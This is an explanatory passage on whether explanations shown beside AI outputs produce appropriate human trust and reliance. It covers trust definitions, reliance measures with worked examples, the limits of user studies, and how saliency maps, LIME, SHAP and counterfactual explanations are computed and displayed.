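# Explanations shown to users of AI systems, and whether they build appropriate trust

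## What is appropriate trust in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Many AI systems that advise people show an explanation alongside the answer, such as a coloured map over an image, a chart of the factors that counted, or a few sentences of argument. Developers add these explanations largely in the hope that users will trust the system when it deserves trust. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments to test whether this happens. Interpreting those experiments requires knowing what the researchers mean by trust and how they measure it, because the same behaviour can count as a success or a failure depending on how they set up the test.

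Suppose a family doctor is deciding whether to send a patient with a mole to a specialist. An AI system has labelled a photograph of the mole "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. Below the label, the screen shows the photograph again with a heatmap that is red along the mole's ragged lower edge, and a short paragraph that mentions an irregular border and uneven colour. The doctor is the end user, the person who uses the output to decide or act, as opposed to the engineers who build and debug the system. The label is the prediction. The heatmap and the paragraph form the explanation interface, the part of the screen that shows why the system gave that output. To find out what the explanation adds, an experimenter would show other doctors only the photograph and the label, which is called a prediction-only condition.

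### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual definition of trust comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. The paper takes this distinction from a social psychology model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. A doctor may trust a system that checks for melanoma but not open it because the waiting room is full. Or she may have little trust in the system but still refer a patient it flags, because a missed melanoma is so much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

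People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. They also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. A doctor could have the right level of trust, on average, in a system that is right nine times in ten and still have no idea which answers are wrong. An explanation shown with each answer has to help the user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

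Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give a definition closer to present AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They say a person trusts a model to do a particular thing, which they call a contract, if the person believes the model can do it and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires the person to perceive a risk. It is also specific to the contract, so the doctor might trust the system to recognise melanoma in sharp photographs but not in blurred ones. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if it is caused by the model's real ability, so that a change in that ability would change the trust. Suppose the doctor trusts the system because the screen looks expensive. Her trust is unwarranted even if the classifier works, because it would stay the same if engineers ruined the classifier. An experimenter can test whether trust is warranted by measuring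 it, making the model worse or better, and measuring it again.

The same paper gives a short argument for why an explanation might help. Suppose two models are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question. The first errs at random. The second is reliable for some groups of cases and unreliable for others, and an explanation reveals which. The second model is no more accurate overall, but the explanation lets a user tell when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation can produce warranted trust directly only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. A layperson who doesn't know what counts as a good reason for calling a mole malignant cannot make that comparison, however simple the explanation. An explanation of a bad model should produce distrust, although researchers often speak of "building" trust.

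Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. These terms should be applied to single decisions, but some authors also apply them to totals. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often than it is right. The paper's own example shows that this total doesn't determine how many decisions are correct. An AI gives ten recommendations on two-option questions, seven of them right, and a person follows seven of the ten. If the person follows the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct.

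### Where the demand for explanations came from

The demand for explanations is older than the present kind of AI. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections, used hand-written if-then rules, and a physician puzzled by one of its questions could type WHY to see the rule behind it. Neural networks have no such rules to show. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on explainable AI to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage the systems they work with. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains how the court interpreted this requirement in the Dun & Bradstreet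 Austria case, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had not adequately explained it. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. The customer, however, is not an end user of the system and needs the explanation to contest someone else's decision. An explanation that serves this purpose well may not help a doctor decide whether to believe a system's diagnosis of melanoma.

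### The measures and their formulas

Experimenters have turned reliance into numbers in several ways.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement | final decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all decisions |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) |
| Relative AI reliance | cases where the user switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right |
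| Relative self-reliance | cases where the user kept the right answer ÷ cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong |
| Error recovery | wrong AI answers that the user rejected and replaced with the right one ÷ all wrong AI answers |
| False trust | wrong AI answers that the user accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers |
| Complementary performance | reached if joint accuracy > the higher of (user's accuracy alone, AI's accuracy alone) |

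Agreement is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative, because it doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. Weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, measures how far a user moves towards the AI's answer. If a user first values a flat at 200,000 euros, the AI answers 240,000 and the user settles on 220,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it fully. This measure has the same weakness as agreement, because it doesn't take into account whether the AI's estimate was accurate.

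*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It criticized older measures because a user who ends up with the AI's right answer may have held that answer from the start, without any influence from the AI. In its method, users answer first, see the advice, and can then revise their answer, and only cases where the first answer and the advice differ are counted. Relative AI reliance is how often users who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often users who were right at first keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. A perfect user scores 100% on both measures. A user who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and a user who never follows it scores the opposite.

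Schemmer and colleagues tested the two measures on 200 crowd workers, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After giving their own first answer, half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in it. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlights and 29.6% without (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlights and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance and did not just make people more compliant, since that would have lowered self-reliance. This seems a little generous, because the gain in AI reliance is right at the conventional threshold for significance and a sample of this size could miss a small fall in self-reliance.

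In other data, the two measures moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with similar example cases raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that only scored the input's features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, and the comparison groups differ. Reporting only one of these figures would have made the examples look either helpful or harmful.

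Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who commit to a first answer in the two-step procedure may cling to it, and that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's answer appears. For example, a doctor may see "melanoma" as soon as the photograph opens. In such one-step settings, nobody knows what the user would have answered alone, so the experimenter can only sort the final decisions by whether the AI was right. Error recovery and false trust are measured this way. Among cases where the AI is wrong, error recovery is the share in which the user still reaches the right answer, and false trust is the share in which the user accepts the AI's answer. Despite its name, false trust describes a behaviour. When there are two options, the two shares add up to 100%, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one. With more options they may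 add up to less, because the doctor may rightly reject "melanoma" and then wrongly settle on some other disease.

A recent experiment shows the value of analysing right and wrong AI advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice based on more than one kind of data, either as a single combined verdict or broken down by kind. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined verdict and by 3.8 points with the advice broken down. However, when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a detectable change. The explanations' effect on whether participants followed the advice also did not differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as a better ability to tell good advice from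 bad.

Studies count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. In one combination, the user's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the user keeps it. The older and still common approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed a mistake the user had already made. Rates of over-reliance from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

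Complementary performance is the most demanding standard on the list, and the one that justifies having a person and an AI work on the same case. Schemmer and colleagues require the pair to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, while Schoeffer and colleagues require it only to beat the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, people shown highlights reached 56.3% accuracy, against 53.9% for their own first answers and 50% for the AI on the selected reviews. The improvement over the unaided human was not statistically significant, and Schemmer and colleagues report that their participants did not reach complementary performance.

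### One hundred decisions

An invented example shows how these measures come apart. The task has two options. Without an explanation, users accept 80% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With an explanation they accept 90% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right answers that users accept and b the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

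accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The first term counts the good advice users took. The second counts the bad advice they turned down, which leaves them with the right answer when there are only two options. Here are the results for 100 decisions with an AI that is right 70% of the time and 100 with one that is right 50% of the time.

| Per 100 decisions | AI right 70%, no explanation | AI right 70%, explanation | AI right 50%, no explanation | AI right 50%, explanation |
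|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 56 | 63 | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 15 | 10.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Correct decisions | 71 | 73.5 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 71 | 82.5 | 65 | 77.5 |

The explanation raises accuracy by 2.5 points with the better AI, which is right 70% of the time, and lowers it by 2.5 points with the worse one, which is right half the time. In both cases, it increases the share of good advice that users accept by 10 percentage points and the share of bad advice by 15. It therefore raises accuracy only if good advice is more than one and a half times as common as bad, which means the AI must be right more than 60% of the time. An experimenter's choice of test cases can thus determine whether the explanation appears to help or hurt.

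The gap between how often users accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones shrank from 30 points to 25. By this simple measure, users' discrimination, their ability to tell good advice from bad, got worse in both cases, including the one where accuracy rose. Error recovery fell from 50% to 35%.

There are other ways to measure discrimination besides the gap, and here the choice matters. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, converts the two acceptance rates into units of the bell curve before subtracting one from the other. Its measure, d′, rises slightly in this example, from 0.84 to 0.90, because the step from 80% to 90% is large on that scale. Schoeffer and colleagues' index of reliance quality, which runs from 0 (the worst accuracy possible at the given level of agreement) to 1 (the best), also rises with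 the 70% AI, from 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who prefers these measures would say that the explanation mostly made users more willing to accept whatever the AI told them and left their ability to discriminate about the same. Even then, the explanation did not help them catch errors, which may be what matters most to the doctor.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general result behind the example. If users cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept the same share of both, their accuracy rises as they accept more advice, provided the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, such users score 50% if they accept half its answers and 66% if they accept 90%, but never more than 70%. A gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood an explanation, since a message urging people to agree could have had the same effect.

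*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance narrowly, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It compares people's performance with the payoff that a rational decision-maker would expect on the same task. It then divides any shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they should not. An explanation could reduce either loss. A designer would want to know which, because telling users how accurate the system is may be enough to correct their overall rate of reliance.

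### What limits the studies

Many experiments measure trust by asking participants to rate a statement such as "I trust this AI" on a five- or seven-point scale, then comparing the average ratings. Such ratings have some connection with behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its advice more, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlights changed relative AI reliance by nine points but hardly changed average trust (4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them).

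People can also give higher trust ratings to an explanation with which they miss more of the AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI gave a recommendation, which was wrong in a quarter of the cases. For half the photographs, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and for the other half it was four similar plates. People trusted the AI more with the ingredient list (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and most of them preferred it. Yet when the recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the similar plates. When the recommendation was right,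 their accuracy was similar with both explanations.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire on how predictable a system feels and gave it to 200 people who worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but people did not predict its answers any better. When the experimenters made the program behave more randomly, people predicted it worse but did not feel that it had become less predictable. Higher trust was associated with worse prediction. Still, people who felt able to predict the program were somewhat better at it. Asking people about something close to the behaviour being studied seems to predict that behaviour better than asking about trust in general.

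That experiment, like many others, scored people on how well they predicted what the system would do. The task is convenient because a person who can predict a model's answers has presumably understood something about the model. But end users have a different task, such as a doctor deciding whether a patient has melanoma. Buçinca and colleagues tested both kinds of task with their meals. When they told participants the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide, participants trusted it more if the explanation showed similar plates. When participants had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, they trusted it more if the explanation listed ingredients. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas in a real decision they can skip it, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many do. Merely asking people to think aloud may also change which explanation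 they prefer. In a small follow-up, 11 people talked through their decisions as they made them, and they preferred the similar plates.

If trust requires risk, it cannot be measured with an online task that participants could solve without help and in which errors have no consequences. Jacovi and colleagues say that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness. They searched ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for research on explanations of language models, for tasks laborious enough that a person would need help and serious enough that an error would do harm, and found two or three. Five years later, the situation has improved little. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly laypeople and crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. *Do People Appropriately Rely on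 AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, likewise concludes that the field largely overlooks realistic decisions. The experiments are still useful, because laypeople do judge hotel reviews and the fat in their meals, and a simulated AI lets the experimenter control exactly where the errors fall, but it is hard to generalize from them to a clinic.

Experimenters have a good reason to show people more AI mistakes than they would normally meet. The classifier in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time, so 16 reviews drawn at random would have contained about two errors per participant, too few to learn much about how people handle errors. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose eight reviews that it got right and eight that it got wrong. This is sensible for measuring relative self-reliance, but any figure for overall accuracy then describes an AI that is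 right only half the time, which nobody would deploy. With the invented acceptance rates from the example, an explanation lowers users' accuracy by 2.5 points when the AI is right 50% of the time, but raises it by 6.5 points, from 75.8% to 82.3%, when the AI is right 86% of the time. (In the second case, users would reach 86% by accepting all the advice.) The acceptance rates themselves may also shift, since people tend to rely too much on an AI that performs well and too little on one that performs badly, as Schoeffer and colleagues note from earlier work. If a study reports acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, a hospital can at least redo the calculation for the accuracy of its own system, which it can't do from the change in overall accuracy alone.

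## How does an interface produce an explanation of an AI's output?

The doctor's screen showed a heatmap and a short paragraph beside the label "melanoma". Software produces the two in different ways, and they suit different questions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) matches the common forms of explanation to questions a user might ask. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the output up or down, and suits "Why this answer?" and "Why not another one?" A counterfactual explanation describes an input that would have got a different output, and suits "How could the answer change?" Similar examples suit "What else gets this answer?" The list has no form for "Is the AI right this time?", so the doctor has to work that out from the answers to the other questions.

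Most methods produce post-hoc explanations, meaning a separate procedure generates the explanation after the model has given its output. Developers can therefore add explanations to a model they already have. But the procedure has its own settings, and changing them can change the explanation users see even when the model's output stays the same.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Occlusion is one way to make such a map, and it requires no access to the inside of the model. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether an image classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier again and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. They repeated this across the whole picture,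 moving the square each time.

Suppose the mole classifier gives melanoma a score of 0.90. When the program covers the ragged lower edge, the score falls to 0.40, so the program records a drop of 0.50 for that spot. When it covers a patch of healthy skin, the score falls only to 0.89, so it records 0.01. If the photograph is 224 × 224 pixels and the program moves a 32-pixel square 16 pixels at a time, the square has 13 × 13 positions. The program runs the classifier once for each position and gets a grid of 169 numbers to colour in.

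When Zeiler and Fergus used a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the network's top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the network's last convolutional layer responded most strongly to the text on the car, yet the label depended most on the wheel. The feature a network detects most strongly may therefore not be the one that decides its label.

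Occlusion has two weaknesses. First, the grey square adds straight edges to the picture, which may themselves affect the classifier's score. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels to reduce this risk. Second, occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If the mole's ragged border and its uneven colour would each be enough for the label "melanoma", covering either one leaves the score high, so the map shows almost nothing even though both support the label.

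Grad-CAM produces a map from one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which takes far less computation than 169 runs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). Each layer contains many feature maps. These are grids of numbers, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a ragged edge, appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, because its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position in the image.

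The method then needs to know which patterns matter for the label. For every cell of every feature map, the program computes a gradient, which is how fast the class score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each feature map and uses the averages as weights:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × sum of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all cells

L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ is the kth feature map, αₖ is its weight, and Z is the number of cells in the map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. L is the finished map, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph and lays over it in colour.

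An invented example has two feature maps of four cells each. Map 1 responds to ragged edges and map 2 to smooth, even colour. The gradients for the melanoma score are in brackets.

| Part of the photograph | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Finished map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 (0.2) | 3 (−0.4) | −1.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 (0.4) | 0 (−0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 4 (0.8) | 0 (−0.5) | 2 | 2 |
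| Bottom right | 2 (0.6) | 1 (−0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.5 for map 2. The weighted sum for the bottom left is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2, the highest value, so the doctor sees red there. The right side gets a faint tint and the top left gets none.

The smooth colour in the top left counted against melanoma, but the last step turned its value of −1.5 into zero, so on the screen it looks the same as skin that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that without this step the map sometimes highlighted more than the target object. A doctor who wonders why the system didn't choose "harmless" would need a second map for that label. The method can produce one because it computes a separate map for each class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the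 cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

Real Grad-CAM maps are coarse too. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 cells wide, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The program blends neighbouring cells when it enlarges the grid, which creates a rounded glow. The outline of that glow is therefore no evidence that the network followed the outline of the mole. To recover detail, the researchers multiplied the map by a finer one from another method, which brought out the stripes on the cat.

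Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gives every pixel its own score. It addresses a problem with plain gradients, which can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the input. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a baseline, often a black image, and average the gradients along the straight path from there to the actual picture:

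contribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the path

In the small example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The contributions of all pixels always add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score. The program approximates the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The contributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a completely black pixel has a difference of zero and so gets a contribution of zero. This is a problem for pictures of moles, where the darkest spots may be the alarming ones.

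Whichever method produces it, a saliency map can show where the relevant area is but not what the AI does with the information there, as Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Red along the lower edge of the mole may mean that the shape of the border affected the score, or its colour, or a hair lying across it. Radiologists have the same problem with a red patch on a lung scan. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes concept-based methods as one response. A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as an irregular border, and pictures that do not, then finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. The program then reports in what share of cases more of the concept would raise the score for melanoma. The doctor can then see whether irregular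 borders generally affect the model's score, but not whether the border affected it in this photograph.

### How colour and thresholds change a map

A saliency map starts as a grid of numbers, and someone has to decide how to colour it. In the invented Grad-CAM example, the right-hand cells have a quarter of the highest value. Selvaraju and colleagues used a threshold of 15% of the maximum when drawing boxes around objects. If the program shows everything above that threshold, the map covers three quarters of the photograph. At a threshold of 50%, only the bottom left remains. A doctor might conclude from the first version that the whole mole looked suspicious, and from the second that one part of its edge did.

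Many programs also scale each map so that its own highest value becomes red. If covering the most important patch lowers the score by 0.50 in one photograph and by 0.02 in another, both patches appear red, and the doctor cannot see that the second hardly matters. The meaning of the colours also varies. In the opening illustration of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks strong evidence in the Grad-CAM pictures, while blue marks it in the occlusion pictures beside them.

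Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how such choices affect people. They divided 90 people into three groups. One group saw Grad-CAM maps as masks, which show only the areas above a threshold, another as contour lines, and the third as heatmaps. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw nine versions of one map with different thresholds or colour ranges and picked those that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because the display would make little difference if the fit were obviously good or bad.

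As maps fit the object better, the number of versions that people accepted rose nearly twice as steeply with heatmaps and contours as with masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The first participant seemed to disregard the areas around the bear that the heatmaps showed in dimmer colours. A mask can't show that difference. On average, people accepted 3.59 versions of a map that spilled over the object and 2.41 of a map that missed part of it. Higher thresholds made the first kind of map look better, and lower thresholds improved the second.

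A designer could therefore make a mediocre map look well placed just by moving a slider. The experiment was narrow in scope, because participants judged whether a map fitted an object and made no decision with an AI's help. Even so, when two studies find different effects of "heatmaps", differences in how they were displayed may be part of the reason. According to the review for radiologists, the overlay's opacity and position on the screen can also affect how a clinician responds.

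### Scores for words and table entries

AI systems often assess text or tables of facts. The usual explanation for these is a list of words or facts with a score for each, rather than a heatmap over a picture. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment described earlier were an explanation of this kind.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which finds such scores by experimenting on the model. The paper's example is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME treats each item in the record as either on or off, then proceeds as follows.

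1. It makes many altered copies of the record with some items switched off at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and notes the flu score.
3. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple sum to the results, using only a few items.

In the last step, LIME looks for the sum with the smallest total of

weight × (model's score − sum's score)²

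over all the copies. The result might be: flu score ≈ 0.3 + 0.3 for sneezing + 0.25 for headache − 0.15 for no fatigue. The screen then shows three bars, green for sneezing and headache, which support the prediction, and red for the absence of fatigue, which counts against it. For photographs, the switches are patches of similar pixels, and switching one off turns it grey.

The sum is only meant to match the model for patients similar to this one. A complicated model may behave quite differently for other patients, and if its behavior is very irregular even among similar patients, no simple sum will fit it. The choice of switches also limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint. Switching patches of a photograph on and off can't reveal this, because the tint covers the whole image.

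Despite their limits, these scores can reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Any reader can see that these words are a bad reason for the classification, but only a specialist could make that judgment about obscure laboratory values.

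SHAP uses a stricter rule for sharing out the credit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. For a model, the players are the input features and the payoff is the difference between this person's score and the average score. The value for feature i is

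φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, S is any set of features that doesn't include i, and f(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. The fraction makes the result an average over all possible orders of revealing the features.

Two features have only two possible orders, so the full calculation is short. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt to score applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Suppose also that the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

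| | Debt of £10,000 | No debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Income of £45,000 | 80 | 80 |

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 20, and the bank refuses the application. The average score across all four kinds of applicant is 60. The expected score is (20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 40 given only the applicant's income, and (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50 given only the debt.

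If income comes first, it lowers the expected score from 60 to 40, a change of −20, and the debt then lowers it from 40 to 20, another −20. If the debt comes first, it lowers the score from 60 to 50, or −10, and income then lowers it from 50 to 20, or −30. The averages are −25 for income and −15 for debt. On the screen they appear as a bar chart that leads from the average to this applicant (one block is five points):

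```
Average applicant    60  ████████████
Income of £30,000   -25         █████
Debt of £10,000     -15      ███
This applicant       20  ████
```

The chart shows which facts counted and by how much. The bar for the debt measures how much the score falls, averaged over the two orders, when one learns of the debt. That differs from the effect of removing the debt while everything else about the applicant stays the same. The table shows that without the debt the score would be 60, and the bank would lend. From the chart, the applicant may think that paying off the debt would win back only 15 points and raise the score to 35, which is still too low.

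The bars also depend on whom the program compares the applicant with. If the comparison group contains only people who earn £30,000, the average is 40, income gets a bar of zero and debt gets −20. Both charts are correct, but income looks like the main problem only in the first. If the interface doesn't show the comparison group, the applicant can't tell which chart they are seeing.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, as they do here (60 − 25 − 15 = 20). A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee give other weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values. Exact calculation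 soon becomes impractical, since 20 features form more than a million sets, so programs use samples and approximations.

Other reasonable conditions lead to other methods, so the proof doesn't settle which method is best. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals the smaller of two inputs. The first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, so the score ends at 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is always the smaller one as the two rise together. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because the score stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. A user who sees only one result has no way of knowing that the other exists.

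### Counterfactuals and similar cases

The most useful information for the refused applicant, shown in the table, is that the bank would have lent without the debt or with an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a statement that the model gave a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have given another score if those variables had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. They consider the ideal counterfactual to be one that changes the values as little as possible.

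A program can find a counterfactual by altering the input, running the model, keeping the versions that flip the decision and picking the one closest to the original. This requires a measure of closeness, and it isn't obvious whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than £10,000 less debt. One common approach divides each change by how much that feature usually varies. If incomes typically vary by £20,000 and debts by £5,000, the rise in income counts as 0.75 and paying off the debt counts as 2. The program would then recommend the higher income, although the applicant may have savings that could clear the debt immediately. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change.

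Wachter and colleagues also stress that a counterfactual describes how the output depends on outside facts and reveals little of the model's internal logic. They count this as an advantage, because laypeople can understand the explanation and companies can keep their trade secrets. But it also limits what the user learns. The two counterfactuals do not reveal, for example, that the model ignores debt when income is high. An anchor explanation, which Haag describes as the logical opposite of a counterfactual, would reveal this because it names conditions under which the output stays the same, such as "with an income of £45,000, the bank lends whatever the debt". A counterfactual also does not show that the model is right about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. Saying that the trust would vanish if the birthday were different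 explains the belief but does not make it more sensible.

Counterfactuals also exist for images. The review for radiologists describes a mammogram that a model has classified as high-risk, shown next to an altered version with a smaller or smoother lesion that the model would classify as low-risk. For the doctor with the mole photograph, an altered picture with a smooth border and the label "harmless" would show that the shape of the border matters, which the heatmap could not. But the picture-editing program must make only realistic changes, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier's label is often a faint speckle that people can't see, which would teach her nothing about moles. If the program also lightens the colour as it smooths the border, she still won't know which change flipped the label.

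An explanation by similar examples shows cases that resemble the present one. Typically, the program turns each picture into a list of numbers taken from inside the network, measures the distance between lists and shows the nearest pictures from its collection with their known diagnoses. The four similar plates in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues were an explanation of this kind. Some models learn typical image parts, known as prototypes, for each class and base the prediction on how closely the new picture matches them, so the explanation needs no separate procedure.

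Doctors are used to comparing a case with earlier ones, so they can easily understand this form of explanation, but it doesn't show what makes the cases similar. The network may match two photographs because the moles have a similar shape or because the camera and lighting were the same. If the program shows the four nearest cases of any kind and three turned out to be harmless, the doctor has reason to doubt the label "melanoma". But a program that shows only the nearest melanomas will always find some, whatever is in the photograph. The review also advises clinicians to check whether the stored cases represent their own patients.

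### Explanations in words

The paragraph under the heatmap mentioned an irregular border and uneven colour. A program could have produced those words in at least four ways, and the doctor could not tell from the words which one it had used.

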